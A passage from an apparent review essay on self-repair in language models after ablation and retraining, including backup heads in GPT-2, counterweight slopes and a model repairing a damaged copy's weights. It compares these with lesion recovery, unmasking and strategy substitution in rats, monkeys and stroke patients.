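Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because it contributes less when the core's signal is stronger, while a unit with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

Suppose a hypothetical counterweight has an own contribution of −0.1 and a $\gamma$ of −0.4. In the intact model it contributes −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5, so it opposes the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.1, and at −1 it contributes +0.3. An experimenter who measured it only in the intact model and at a dose of −1 would see it change from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, and might conclude that it had switched on, even though its response to the core was the same throughout.

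On true statements, a Gemma-2 neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributed 1.42 logits against the correct answer in the intact model and 0.47 in its favor at a dose of −1. The model still answered correctly at that dose, and this neuron alone had restored about 17% of the margin lost on true statements.

### Evidence for the straight line

Of the 81 units, 68 responded reliably, meaning that their slopes differed from zero by more than chance would explain. That test does not show that the responses were linear, so Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses (1, 0 and −1) and then ran the models at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. A typical prediction was off by 9% of the unit's range.

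The new doses lay between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut the squared error to about a quarter, so the true responses bend slightly. Most level off beyond a dose of −1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it follows one straight line.

It also measures averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements. A unit that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, could still produce a smooth average. Ruling this out would require looking at the responses on single pairs.

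The weights were fixed throughout, so they provide separate evidence that the coupling existed before the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the direction the core writes to the residual stream matches the directions each later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match does not distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. It is therefore evidence that the core and the later unit were already connected, but not specifically that the later unit was already opposing the core.

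A close match has no effect if the signal cannot reach the unit. One neuron in Qwen2.5 closely matched a core neuron but was in the same layer, so it could not receive that neuron's output. Its slope was about 1/68 of the value predicted from the match alone.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of two name movers from one version towards the other. Of the ten later heads they examined, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other six were the third name mover and five heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups.

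An eighth head, the other one known to oppose the right name, gave a curved response at first. It seemed to receive the name movers' signal largely through the copy-suppression head. When the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head, a straight line explained 97% of the variation, up from 41%.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a passive release of couplings that existed before the ablation. On this view, the backups were already responding to the name movers' output, and the ablation only changed that output.

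### Backups that look idle

Gong and colleagues start from the opposite possibility. Their proof that a dormant backup can look like an irrelevant component uses a small example, in which the main component and a backup can each supply the same logit signal $w$:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\,q + (1 - q)\,b\,\right] w$$

The main component sets $q$ to 1 when it works, and $q$ is 0 when that component is missing. The backup has an activation $b$ of 1. While the main component works, the model multiplies $b$ by zero, so ablating the backup or adjusting it slightly changes nothing. An irrelevant component would give the same results. Ablating the backup removes the signal only after the main component is gone.

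Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for this difference. It measures the effect of ablating a head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$ of main heads, and subtracts:

$$\text{score}(u) = D(u \mid S) - D(u)$$

$D$ measures the size of the change in the model's logits. If an ablation changes the logit of token $i$ by $v_i$, and the intact model gives that token the probability $p_i$, then

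$$D = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts. Subtracting $\bar{v}$ removes any change that all the logits share, because such a change leaves the probabilities as they were.

For instance, suppose the intact model gives two tokens equal probability. Ablating a backup head lowers the first token's logit by 0.2 in the intact model and by 0.6 once the main heads are removed. $D$ rises from 0.01 to 0.09, so the score is 0.08. A head whose ablation lowers the logit by 0.6 in both cases scores 0, however important it is.

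Gong and colleagues used GPT-2's three name movers as $S$ and ranked the other 141 heads. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the standard importance scores they calculated from the intact model reached 0.665. The ranking was less impressive near the top, with only four of the eight documented backups among the eight highest-scoring heads.

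The ranking depends on which heads are missing. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal harmed the task and changed the output. With these sets as $S$, the average AUC was only 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to disturbances of that size in general.

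The score also finds heads whose response matters. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs caused a drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. But a large drop alone doesn't show that the heads are backups. Gong and colleagues found a larger drop, 1.97 logits, for heads chosen because their activity rose and fell with the name movers' activity.

Outside this circuit the evidence is weaker. Twelve further tests covered four kinds of main head with three prompt forms each. Each test measured, for every other head, how much performance fell when that head was prevented from responding to the ablation. Heads with higher scores tended to contribute more repair in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, and even for the name movers it was only 0.20. A growing effect is therefore a poor guide to how much repair most heads perform,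 even if it identifies a few important ones.

In the induction tests on eight other models, removing the high-scoring heads always did more damage than removing random ones, but in three of the eight, removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more. The new method had a large advantage over single ablation only in Qwen2.5, where its heads did 22.5 times the damage of random heads, compared with 3.2 times for single ablation. A gradient-based score from the intact model did almost as well there, at 22.4 times. So in most of these models, the heads that mattered after the ablation could also be found before it and did not need to be dormant.

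### Silent, gradual or sudden

"Dormant" can mean that a component contributes nothing in the intact model, or that it does not respond until the loss is large. These are separate properties. The table shows made-up contributions to the correct answer from four components, each of which contributes 0.3 more after a complete ablation.

| Main signal remaining | Opponent | Active backup | Silent, gradual backup | Silent backup with a switch |
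|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first three lie on straight lines with the same slope, so they would count as counterweights under Ahmad and colleagues' law. Even the silent backup in Gong and colleagues' small example would count as one if $q$ could take values between 0 and 1, because its contribution would grow steadily from zero as $q$ fell. The two papers conflict only over the last column, a component that responds to a large loss but not to a small one.

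Gong and colleagues took the measurements that best show where GPT-2's documented backups belong in this table. They reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter instead of removing it all at once.

| Name movers' output remaining | Margin for "Mary" | Size of the backups' output, relative to normal | Further loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 1.04 | 0.062 |
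| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 25% | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 0% | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.104 |

The backups' importance rose in almost equal steps from a nonzero starting value. Together they contributed 0.57 logits towards "Mary" before any ablation. On average they look like the active backup in the first table, so "dormant" is too strong a word for them, and there is no sign that they switched on.

Most of the backups are better described as helpers that the name movers hold back than as "released opposition", because as a group they supported the right name from the start. The copy-suppression head, however, is an opponent in the ordinary sense. Ahmad and colleagues classify a head by its slope, so they count even a head that always supports the right answer as a counterweight if it supports that answer more when the name movers' signal is weaker.

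Other observations suggest that these heads are ready to do the task before anything fails. In the intact model, they already attend to "Mary" about six times as strongly as other heads do. Gong and colleagues found that this attention alone identifies them with an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than conditional co-ablation. This test requires knowing what a name mover does, but it means that the backups can be detected in the intact model. Scoring each head by how much it matters on its own does not find them.

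Rushing and Nanda report that the backups sometimes move names on ordinary text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, without anything the layers in between had written, the backups moved names on the indirect object task as well. Something written in those layers must normally suppress the backups, and the name movers' own output is an obvious candidate.

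### Could a real switch still exist?

Ahmad and colleagues call a component gated if it is barely coupled to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. They acknowledge that nothing in their results rules out gated components. They conjecture more broadly that ablation produces apparent compensation by releasing existing couplings. A single clear case of a gated component would refute that conjecture in the setting where it occurred.

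Gong and colleagues use one head as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for the same head. The results may differ because the interventions did. Setting the name movers to zero removes every name they would have copied, whereas moving their output towards the other sentence replaces "Mary" with "John". A head that responds when no name has been copied would react to the first change but not the second.

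Alternatively, the head may respond too weakly for one version of the test to detect. When Ahmad and colleagues took the replacement values for the later heads from a differently prepared run, all ten heads had reliable slopes, including this one. Reducing the name movers' output in small steps and recording this head alone would help distinguish between the two explanations.

A switch could also exist where nobody has looked. The evidence for the law comes from true-or-false judgements at a single answer position and from ten heads in one small model. The 81 units would not include a backup that works through words unrelated to truth or falsity. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds for other tasks, especially those in which a model writes longer text. The evidence for backups is also narrow, because only GPT-2's indirect object circuit has a documented list of backup heads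 to test against.

### How far this resembles unmasking

The release of a suppressed component resembles unmasking in the cortex, where losing one input stops the inhibition it was driving and reveals a weaker input. In both cases, removing a signal also removes the suppression that depended on it. No synapse or weight needs to change, and the response should be largest where the original connections were strongest.

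The cortex is more likely to contain real switches, because a neuron cannot fire at a rate below zero. In the earlier example, a neuron received an input of 3 from the ring finger, and inhibition fell from 4 to 1 when the middle finger's nerve was cut. If the inhibition falls in proportion to the lost signal, and $s$ is the share of that signal that remains, the neuron's response to the ring finger is

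$$r = \max\left(0,\; 3 - (1 + 3s)\right)$$

The neuron stays silent until a third of the signal is gone, then begins to fire. Its inputs change gradually throughout, but someone recording only its firing would see it switch on. Unlike a neuron's firing rate, an attention head's effect on a logit can be negative as easily as positive, so its opposition is visible in the intact model. Neurons in MLP layers are more like the cortical neuron because their activation functions turn many negative inputs into values near zero, which could keep a neuron almost silent until its input had changed enough.

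The released responses in the brain and GPT-2 also carry different information. Unmasking lets a neuron in the middle finger's part of the map respond to the ring finger, but this cannot restore feeling in the middle finger. When GPT-2 loses its name movers, the backups can still read "Mary" from the text and supply the same answer. The copy-suppression head only stops lowering the logit of "Mary", which adds no such information and helps only while another component still promotes the name.

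## Why do trained networks compensate, and what does retraining add?

Training adjusts a language model's weights to improve its next-token predictions. It never removes GPT-2's name movers to test the model without them, and nor do the model's users. McGrath and colleagues remark that the ability to withstand such damage therefore looks like a waste of parameters. Either training rewards this ability indirectly, or the ability is a side effect of something else that training rewards.

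### Dropout

Some models are trained with dropout, a common technique that sets a random share of the network's activations to zero at each step. This favors components that can stand in for missing ones. Suppose the right token leads its only rival by 2 logits, which gives a loss (the negative logarithm of the right token's probability) of 0.13. If dropout removes the whole lead on one step in ten, the loss on those steps is 0.69 and the average rises to 0.18. A backup that restores 70% of the lead on those steps lowers the average to 0.14, but it would bring no benefit without dropout.

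Dropout is not necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout or related techniques that skip whole layers. Dropout could still strengthen compensation, and Wang and colleagues suggested that it might explain GPT-2's backup heads. To test whether dropout strengthens compensation, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the use of dropout.

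McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might cause "natural dropout". If a weight update occasionally breaks a component, a network that can withstand the failure will have an advantage for the rest of its training. Training can disrupt a model's computation. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) describes three speech language models that collapsed early in fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and were recovering by the tenth step. The worst-affected layers differed between models and steps. But these models recovered through more training, so their recovery isn't evidence that training prepares a network to compensate for such failures once its weights are fixed.

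### A running guess

Another explanation, which Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer improves a running prediction of the next token. On this view, an early component adds a signal to the residual stream that a name needs to be copied, and several later heads are able to copy it. The first of them copies the name and adds a signal that this has been done. If a researcher ablates that head, only the early component's signal remains, so the next capable head copies the name.

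If a head's output marks a job as done, a head that reads its own output in advance should do less. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. When they added three times the normal output of one head in GPT-2 Medium, its direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. But other heads contributed more after the same treatment, and some showed a mix of both responses. LayerNorm may also affect the results, because a large addition to the stream causes it to shrink everything else the head reads.

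Experiments on whole layers provide broader evidence. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-choice accuracy without retraining. They withstood changes to the middle layers best, and swapping two of these did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that not every layer needs the finished output of the layer before. Changing the first layer ruined every model's predictions, apparently because this layer converts tokens into a form that all the others need.

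These results are consistent with iterative refinement, but they don't measure compensation, which would require comparing each layer's direct effect with its total effect.

Lad and colleagues also found that the guess moves steadily towards the final prediction only from about halfway through the network. They applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first half, the prediction remained very uncertain, even though the layers were building up useful information. For example, a simple classifier could detect from the middle layers whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. So "refining a guess about the next token" describes the later layers at most. That is compatible with the Hydra effect, since early layers have almost no direct effect to restore.

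The hypothesis also does not easily explain why the model does not seem to replace some heads, such as induction and S-inhibition heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some functions may be too complex or resource-intensive for several heads to duplicate. But Gong and colleagues found heads that partly support induction when the main induction heads are missing.

### A by-product of suppression

Compensation may also come from components that normally weaken a prediction. Training penalizes overconfidence as well as error. Suppose "Mary" is the right answer 80% of the time in some context. The best margin over the alternative is then ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 logits. If several heads copy the name and together add 3 logits, the average loss is 0.65, compared with 0.50 at the best margin. A later component that cancels 54% of what they add would reduce the margin to about 1.39 logits.

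Suppose a researcher ablates heads that supply half of the 3 logits. The cancellation halves too, so the margin falls by 0.69 instead of 1.5. The researcher would measure 54% self-repair, although training rewarded only accurate confidence.

Suppression is common enough to make this plausible. Lad and colleagues found many neurons in the last layers that lower the probability of particular tokens. In the best-performing Phi models they examined, such neurons made up about a quarter of a layer. Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin's survey of 18 models, in which the contributions that opposed the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those that supported it.

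One result suggests that calibration does not fully explain suppression. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. After 100 passes through the data, the average margin for the right name was 26.83, so the model was almost certain. Caution was unnecessary because the right name in these sentences is always the one that appears only once. Yet the heads that oppose the right name had grown stronger. Part of this growth may have been automatic, because the copy-suppression head responds to how strongly the model predicts a name.

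Suppression also cannot explain the backup heads that already support the right name in the intact model. They are easier to explain if several heads learn overlapping versions of the same job, as the iterative hypothesis proposes.

Rushing and Nanda raise the further possibility that some compensation is an accident of ablation itself. An ablation can create a combination of activations that no text would produce, and training gave the model no reason to respond to it sensibly. The effect of LayerNorm looks like such an accident. But Ahmad and colleagues found that counterweights also respond when a neuron takes a value it normally has on a matching sentence. That value is natural for the neuron, even if it doesn't fit the rest of the sentence, so counterweights can respond without extreme activations.

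### When the capacity appears

These explanations would be easier to tell apart if researchers knew when self-repair develops. If it is a by-product of suppression, for instance, it should appear together with the suppressing components. The evidence so far is indirect. A direct test would ablate the same heads at many points during pretraining, the model's initial training.

Ahmad and colleagues compared their four models with earlier versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The same later units responded in the same way, so the response must have developed during pretraining. The comparison doesn't show when in pretraining it appeared or whether it developed gradually.

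*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed Pythia-1.4B through pretraining, but it measured a correction that the researchers supplied. They trained a classifier to read the answer from the model's activations. Whenever the model's output disagreed with the classifier, they pushed the activations towards the classifier's answer. This corrected 1.9% of the model's failures at an early checkpoint and 66.8% at the last one. However, the model already responded strongly early in training when the researchers pushed it towards the true answer, so the increase may reflect a better classifier as much as a change in how later layers respond.

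### Retraining a damaged model

Once training resumes, a damaged network can also recover by changing its weights, as a brain does in plastic recovery. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed neurons important for recognizing names of people, places and organizations, then retrained the models. Performance returned within a few passes through the training data. Concepts that had been in later layers reappeared in earlier ones, and individual neurons came to represent both old and new concepts.

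In experiments by Chhabra and colleagues, retraining returned the function to its original place. They first damaged GPT-2 small by training it on wrong answers. One set of sentences taught it to name somebody who was not in the sentence. After three passes, "Mary" still had the highest logit on one prompt, but led "Elizabeth" by only 0.3. Another set taught it to repeat the subject, as in "John gave the drink to John", and the average margin for the right name fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five passes. When the researchers retrained both damaged models on correct sentences, the name movers went back to copying the right name within a few passes.

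The type of damage may explain the difference. Bad training had altered the name movers but left them in place, so further training could reverse the changes. Lo, Cohen and Barez removed neurons, which is closer to a lesion.

Chhabra and colleagues also report that the recovered circuit was stronger than the original, probably because of the extra training. When they trained an undamaged GPT-2 on the same correct sentences, its margin reached 6.32 after a single pass.

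*Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining with direct repair of the weights. The researchers pushed several small models towards hesitation words by adding an unwanted signal to two of their MLP layers, then tested them on 64 sentences that each needed an adjective such as "hot" or "cold".

For the direct repair, a separate language model examined the damaged one and chose which direction to remove from its weights. For comparison, a fixed rule chose the direction instead. The main form of retraining was LoRA, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. A second method, LoReFT, learns a correction to the model's activations. Both methods used 32 examples and 25 training steps. The table gives average accuracy over three versions of the damage.

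| | SmolLM2 | Qwen2.5 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |
| Damaged model | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Repair by fixed rule | 74.5% | 54.2% | 66.1% |
| Repair chosen by a language model | 74.5% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| LoRA | 87.0% | 89.6% | 0% |
| LoReFT | 70.3% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Chosen repair, then LoRA | 95.3% | 100% | 71.4% |

After retraining, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 often scored higher than the original models, so they had both recovered and learned something new about the task. LoReFT is the clearest example of learning to compensate for damage without repairing it, because it raised Qwen2.5's score from 0 to 94.3% without changing any damaged weights. In Pythia, neither retraining method worked until a repair had removed most of the unwanted signal.

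Even the direct repairs did not restore the original weights exactly. Bolla and colleagues give an example in which two of the original weights are (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0). Removing everything in the damaged direction leaves (0, 2), which removes the original 1 along with the added 3. They measured the remaining distance from the original weights on a scale where the damaged model scores 1 and exact restoration scores 0. For the three models in the table, the chosen repairs scored about 0.07.

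### A model that repaired its copy

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could repair a copy of itself without training. They used Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In a copy of each, they overwrote eight rows of one MLP layer's output matrix with noise 200 times as large as the normal variation in its weights. The undamaged model could inspect the copy's weights, write code to change them and test the results. Its only information about the damage was that some values were corrupt.

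The 27-billion-parameter model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and about 162 or less in every other matrix it checked. The model then capped extreme weights in the damaged matrix and in 19 others that it had wrongly identified as damaged. The damaged copy's accuracy on 200 new maths problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the other 19 changes had lowered it. The repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had not used images in its tests.

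The three smaller models failed. The smallest made no edit, and the other two made edits that left their copies at 0%. The difference is clear, but each size had only one attempt, so it is not yet a reliable measure of how the ability grows with size.

The repaired rows did not resemble the originals. Their cosine similarity was 0.002, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The model had only made the noise smaller, but that was enough. Before the experiment, Fan and colleagues had tried weaker noise in the same rows on 24 easy problems. The undamaged model got 69.8% of its answers right, and a copy with noise 20 times the normal variation got 70.8%. The repaired rows were only about half as large as rows with that harmless level of noise. The network could evidently do without the correct values in these rows, so the repair mainly had to stop them from overwhelming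 the other signals in the network.

The recovery was plastic, but the damaged copy did not heal itself, since an undamaged copy did all the diagnosis and editing.

### The same model before and after

An animal's recovery from a lesion combines fast compensation, homeostatic changes such as synaptic scaling, and practice. In an artificial network, researchers can measure fast compensation alone by testing the damaged model before any retraining. After damage to GPT-2's three name movers, fast compensation restores 2.24 logits of the margin, leaving it 0.28 below its original value. If retraining then raised the margin by more than 0.28, the model would perform better than it did before the damage.

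An undamaged copy can serve as a control for practice. If both copies receive the same training, with $m$ as the margin, the recovery beyond ordinary practice is

$$\left(m_{\text{damaged}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{damaged}}^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(m_{\text{intact}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{intact}}^{\text{before}}\right)$$

For instance, if the damaged copy improves from 1.5 to 2.4 and the intact one from 2.5 to 3.0, the recovery beyond practice is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The subtraction assumes that practice helps both copies equally, which may not hold if the intact copy has less room to improve. Neuroscientists can also train healthy animals as controls, but those animals have different brains.

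Researchers can also find out which changed weights matter by copying one layer at a time from the retrained model into the damaged model as it was before retraining, and seeing which layers restore the function. In a similar experiment, Chhabra and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of a fine-tuned GPT-2 into the original model, one head at a time, on the same sentences. Researchers can't transfer synapses this way from a recovered brain into the same brain as it was just after the injury.

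Researchers can also restore the original name movers after retraining, whereas they cannot return destroyed tissue to an animal. If the retrained model performs the same with or without them, the rest of the network has learned to perform the task without them. If restoring them makes the model overconfident, the new weights have duplicated their function.

Finally, researchers can retrain the same damaged model many times, changing only the order of the training examples. This would show whether function always returns to the same heads or whether the heads vary by chance. When two animals recover differently from the same lesion, the cause could be chance or a difference between their brains before the injury.

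## When performance survives damage, is the task done the same way?

After damage, an animal or a network can regain its old score by doing the task in a different way, which is called strategy substitution. For example, if a man with a paralysed hand presses a light switch with his elbow, he will score as recovered on a test that records only whether the light comes on.

Substitution can mislead researchers who want to know what a brain area does. An animal that relied on area A may soon perform normally after A is destroyed because it now does the task in a way that doesn't require A. Researchers might wrongly conclude that the task never needed A, or that area B has taken over A's function. B may be essential to the new method without computing anything that A computed.

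Stroke researchers distinguish true recovery from compensation. *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke* gives the definitions of an expert group, the Stroke Recovery and Rehabilitation Roundtable. True recovery means that the movement patterns a person had before the injury return. Compensation, in this narrower sense, means that the person reaches the same goal by using intact parts of the body in new movement patterns.

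### Old scores, new movements

Much of the evidence comes from rats that reach for food pellets with one forepaw. Damage to the motor cortex makes them fail more often, but with training they often return to their earlier scores, as *Automated Assessment of Endpoint and Kinematic Features of Skilled Reaching in Rats* notes. *Loss of the innate cortical engram for action patterns* (2000) reports how such rats moved as well as how often they succeeded. At first they had extreme difficulty making the reaching movement. Their success improved substantially over two weeks, but they achieved it by using other movements, and the normal movement did not return.

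Damage can be invisible in a count of successes. In *Motor improvements after focal cortical ischemia in adult rats* (2005), researchers trained rats on the reaching task, caused a small stroke in the forelimb area of the motor cortex, and tested them for up to three weeks. Success rates stayed at their earlier level, but the rats' forelimb movements had changed permanently.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. *Long-term functional recovery and compensation after cerebral ischemia in rats* distinguishes between successful reaches and pellets obtained by any means. Twenty-five days after a stroke, untreated rats still made fewer successful reaches than uninjured rats, but they could get pellets in other ways. Rats given an anti-inflammatory drug soon after the stroke were back at the uninjured rats' success rate of about 50%. Counting every pellet obtained could have hidden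 much of the untreated rats' deficit.

People also change how they reach after a stroke. In *Compensatory strategies for reaching in stroke*, Cirstea and Levin (2000) compared nine patients with weakness on the right side with nine healthy people. While seated, each person made 40 pointing movements with the right arm. The patients' movements were less accurate and their elbows and shoulders were poorly coordinated, but even the most severely impaired could bring the hand to the target. All but one of the patients moved the trunk to reach it, which healthy people don't normally do for a target like this. The mildly impaired patients tended to move more like healthy people. Cirstea and Levin suggest that patients may stop relying on the trunk once the arm has recovered beyond some critical level.

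Some patients may never reach that point. *Recovery of kinematic arm function in well-performing people with subacute stroke* followed people with only minor impairments. Three months after the stroke, their movements took no longer than those of healthy people. But they leaned further forward and extended the elbow more slowly, and neither difference had shrunk after a year. *Translational Value of Skilled Reaching Assessment in Clinical and Preclinical Studies* warns that clinical scores often mistake such subtle compensation for recovery.

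### Changes in the brain's maps

A new way of doing a task can also change the brain, and the change may look like one area taking over from another. Nudo (2013), in *Recovery after brain injury*, describes rats whose reaching improved over five weeks, without special training, after damage to their equivalent of the primary motor cortex. The forelimb map in a nearby premotor area was still its normal size, but stimulation now produced finger movements at fewer sites and movements nearer the shoulder at more sites. If this area had taken over control of the original finger movements, we would expect the finger part of the map to have grown. Nudo suggests that the map instead reflects the rats' new way of moving.

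Practice after brain damage can change the brain's map of the hand. Researchers damaged part of the hand area in the brains of squirrel monkeys. In monkeys that recovered without training, the remaining hand area shrank, while in those that practised with the impaired hand, it kept its size or grew.

Silencing the supposed replacement area can show that the recovered behaviour depends on it, but not how the animal does the task. In an experiment that Nudo describes, monkeys recovered from damage to the primary motor cortex, but their deficits returned when researchers silenced the premotor cortex. This would happen whether the premotor cortex was producing the old movements or new ones.

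### Lashley's maze

The American psychologist Karl Lashley studied rats that could still run a maze after losing much of their cortex. In 1929 he argued that the size of the deficit depends on how much cortex is missing, whichever part it is, and that one area can take over the function of another, which he called equipotentiality.

*Mass Function and Equipotentiality* (Thomas, 1970) describes one of Lashley's procedures. Rats ran a maze until they completed ten error-free trials in a row. After ten days without practice, they ran it again until they met the same standard. Lashley then removed part of the cortex, waited another ten days and retrained them, counting their errors. This measured whether a rat could still get through the maze, but not how it found the way.

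Rats can use several senses in a maze, which could produce Lashley's result without any area taking over from another. Suppose sight, touch and smell each depend on a different area of cortex, and a rat makes ten more errors for each sense it loses. Errors would then rise with the amount of cortex destroyed, regardless of location. Honzik reported in 1936 that losing smell slowed maze learning considerably more in blind rats than in sighted ones, so rats apparently rely more on smell when they cannot see.

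Thomas found that the location of the damage did matter in Lashley's own data. He divided the rats with smaller lesions into groups and compared their errors before and after surgery. The parieto-occipital cortex in the table is towards the back of the brain and includes visual areas.

| Cortex destroyed | Rats | Location of damage | Errors after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5–4.9% | 5 | Parieto-occipital | No significant change |
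| 6.1–8.7% | 5 | Mainly elsewhere | Fewer |
| 9.7–11.0% | 5 | Entirely parieto-occipital | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | 5 | Included parieto-occipital cortex | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | 4 | Parietal, with frontal or temporal | More |
| 11.6–14.9% | 4 | Little or no parieto-occipital damage | No significant change |

The last group had only four rats, so the test could have detected only a very consistent deficit. But its test statistic was 6.5, close to the 8 expected if surgery had no effect. Lesion size also mattered, since the smallest parieto-occipital lesions did no detectable harm. Some rats made few errors after losing as much as 31% of the cortex, but their lesions had largely spared the parietal region.

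The use of other senses cannot explain everything about these areas. Goodale and Dale (1981), in *Radial-maze performance in the rat following lesions of posterior neocortex*, trained rats on a maze with eight arms, then removed their eyes, their visual cortex or both. Rats that lost only their eyes did slightly worse than rats that had a sham operation, so they could manage largely without sight. Both groups that lost the visual cortex did very badly. One of those groups also had no eyes, so the damage to its cortex must have removed something other than sight. A rat may therefore cope with blindness by using other senses and still need its visual cortex to do so.

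### How researchers expose a new method

Filming the movements reveals a substitution only if the new method looks different. When it doesn't, researchers can run a probe trial, in which they change the task so that the old and new methods would give different results.

In *A robust role for motor cortex* (2023), Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues had rats cross a course of obstacles. On repeated crossings, rats with motor cortex lesions showed no impairment on many measures, but they were clearly impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed. Lopes and colleagues propose that the motor cortex helps an animal respond quickly to unexpected situations, while areas below the cortex can control routine movement. If so, the lesioned rats may have made ordinary crossings the same way as before, because intact rats may not need the motor cortex for them either. The collapsing obstacles showed that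 the lesioned rats had lost an ability, but not that they had adopted a new strategy.

An older experiment described by Lopes and colleagues shows a substitution more directly. Monkeys took food from round holes of different sizes. Intact monkeys pinched the food between their fingers. After experimenters cut both sides of the corticospinal tract, which connects the cortex to the spinal cord, the monkeys mostly could not pinch and instead clasped the food with a coarser grip. Either grip could succeed in a test with only large holes, but a small hole favours the pinch.

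Researchers can also block the alternative way of doing the task. *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* reports that researchers restrained the patient's trunk in half of the studies it reviews. A patient who still reaches the target can do so with the arm alone, while one whose hand now stops short was using the trunk to make up the distance. In a maze, researchers can remove smells or sounds as well as light, because a rat that loses only one cue may switch to another.

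### Switching and learning

An animal that does a task differently after an injury may be using a method it already knew. Healthy people lean forward to reach something beyond arm's length, so Cirstea and Levin's patients may just have started leaning for nearer targets. Switching to a familiar method needs no new synaptic change and can be a form of fast compensation, whereas learning a new method is plastic recovery.

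Some switches seem to happen early. *Functional testing in animal models of spinal cord injury* notes that uninjured rats swim with their hindlimbs and use their forelimbs only to steer and avoid obstacles. Soon after a spinal injury paralyses the hindlimbs, they swim with their forelimbs. The rats that recovered their reaching over two weeks are harder to classify. They may have learned the new movements through practice, but swelling also subsides and neurons regain their excitability during that time. If rats that had not practised succeeded with the new movements on their first attempts after two weeks, practice could not explain their success.

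An animal can also learn when to use a method it already has. The mice that had learned to detect patterns without their visual cortex seem to have done this.

Sometimes an animal learns to avoid a method that would still work. Nudo describes monkeys that stopped using an arm after losing sensation in it, and still did not use it three to six months later. When experimenters restrained the other arm, the monkeys used the affected one much better. Edward Taub and his collaborators, who call this learned non-use, suggest that early failures discourage the animal from trying again. Relying on the good arm had hidden the monkeys' remaining ability, so an animal that adopts a new strategy may still be able to use the old one.

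### Another route within one forward pass

When GPT-2 loses its name movers, the backup heads also find "Mary" and copy it to the output. The components are different but the method is much the same, whereas strategy substitution would require a different rule.

Suppose an ablated model can no longer detect which name appears twice. It could still complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" correctly by outputting the first name in the sentence. It would then get a perfect score on a test that used only this word order. If the sentence instead began "When John and Mary went to the store", the model would output "John", which is wrong.

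A score alone would not show whether a damaged model does the task the same way. GPT-2 still preferred the right name on most prompts without its name movers and their backups. The remaining components could have been applying the original rule less reliably, or applying a simpler rule that happens to work on most of those prompts. Swapping the names or adding a third person to the sentence would help distinguish the two.

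If a frozen model uses an alternative rule within a single pass, its weights must already support that rule, even if the intact model rarely uses it.

### Writing out a missing step

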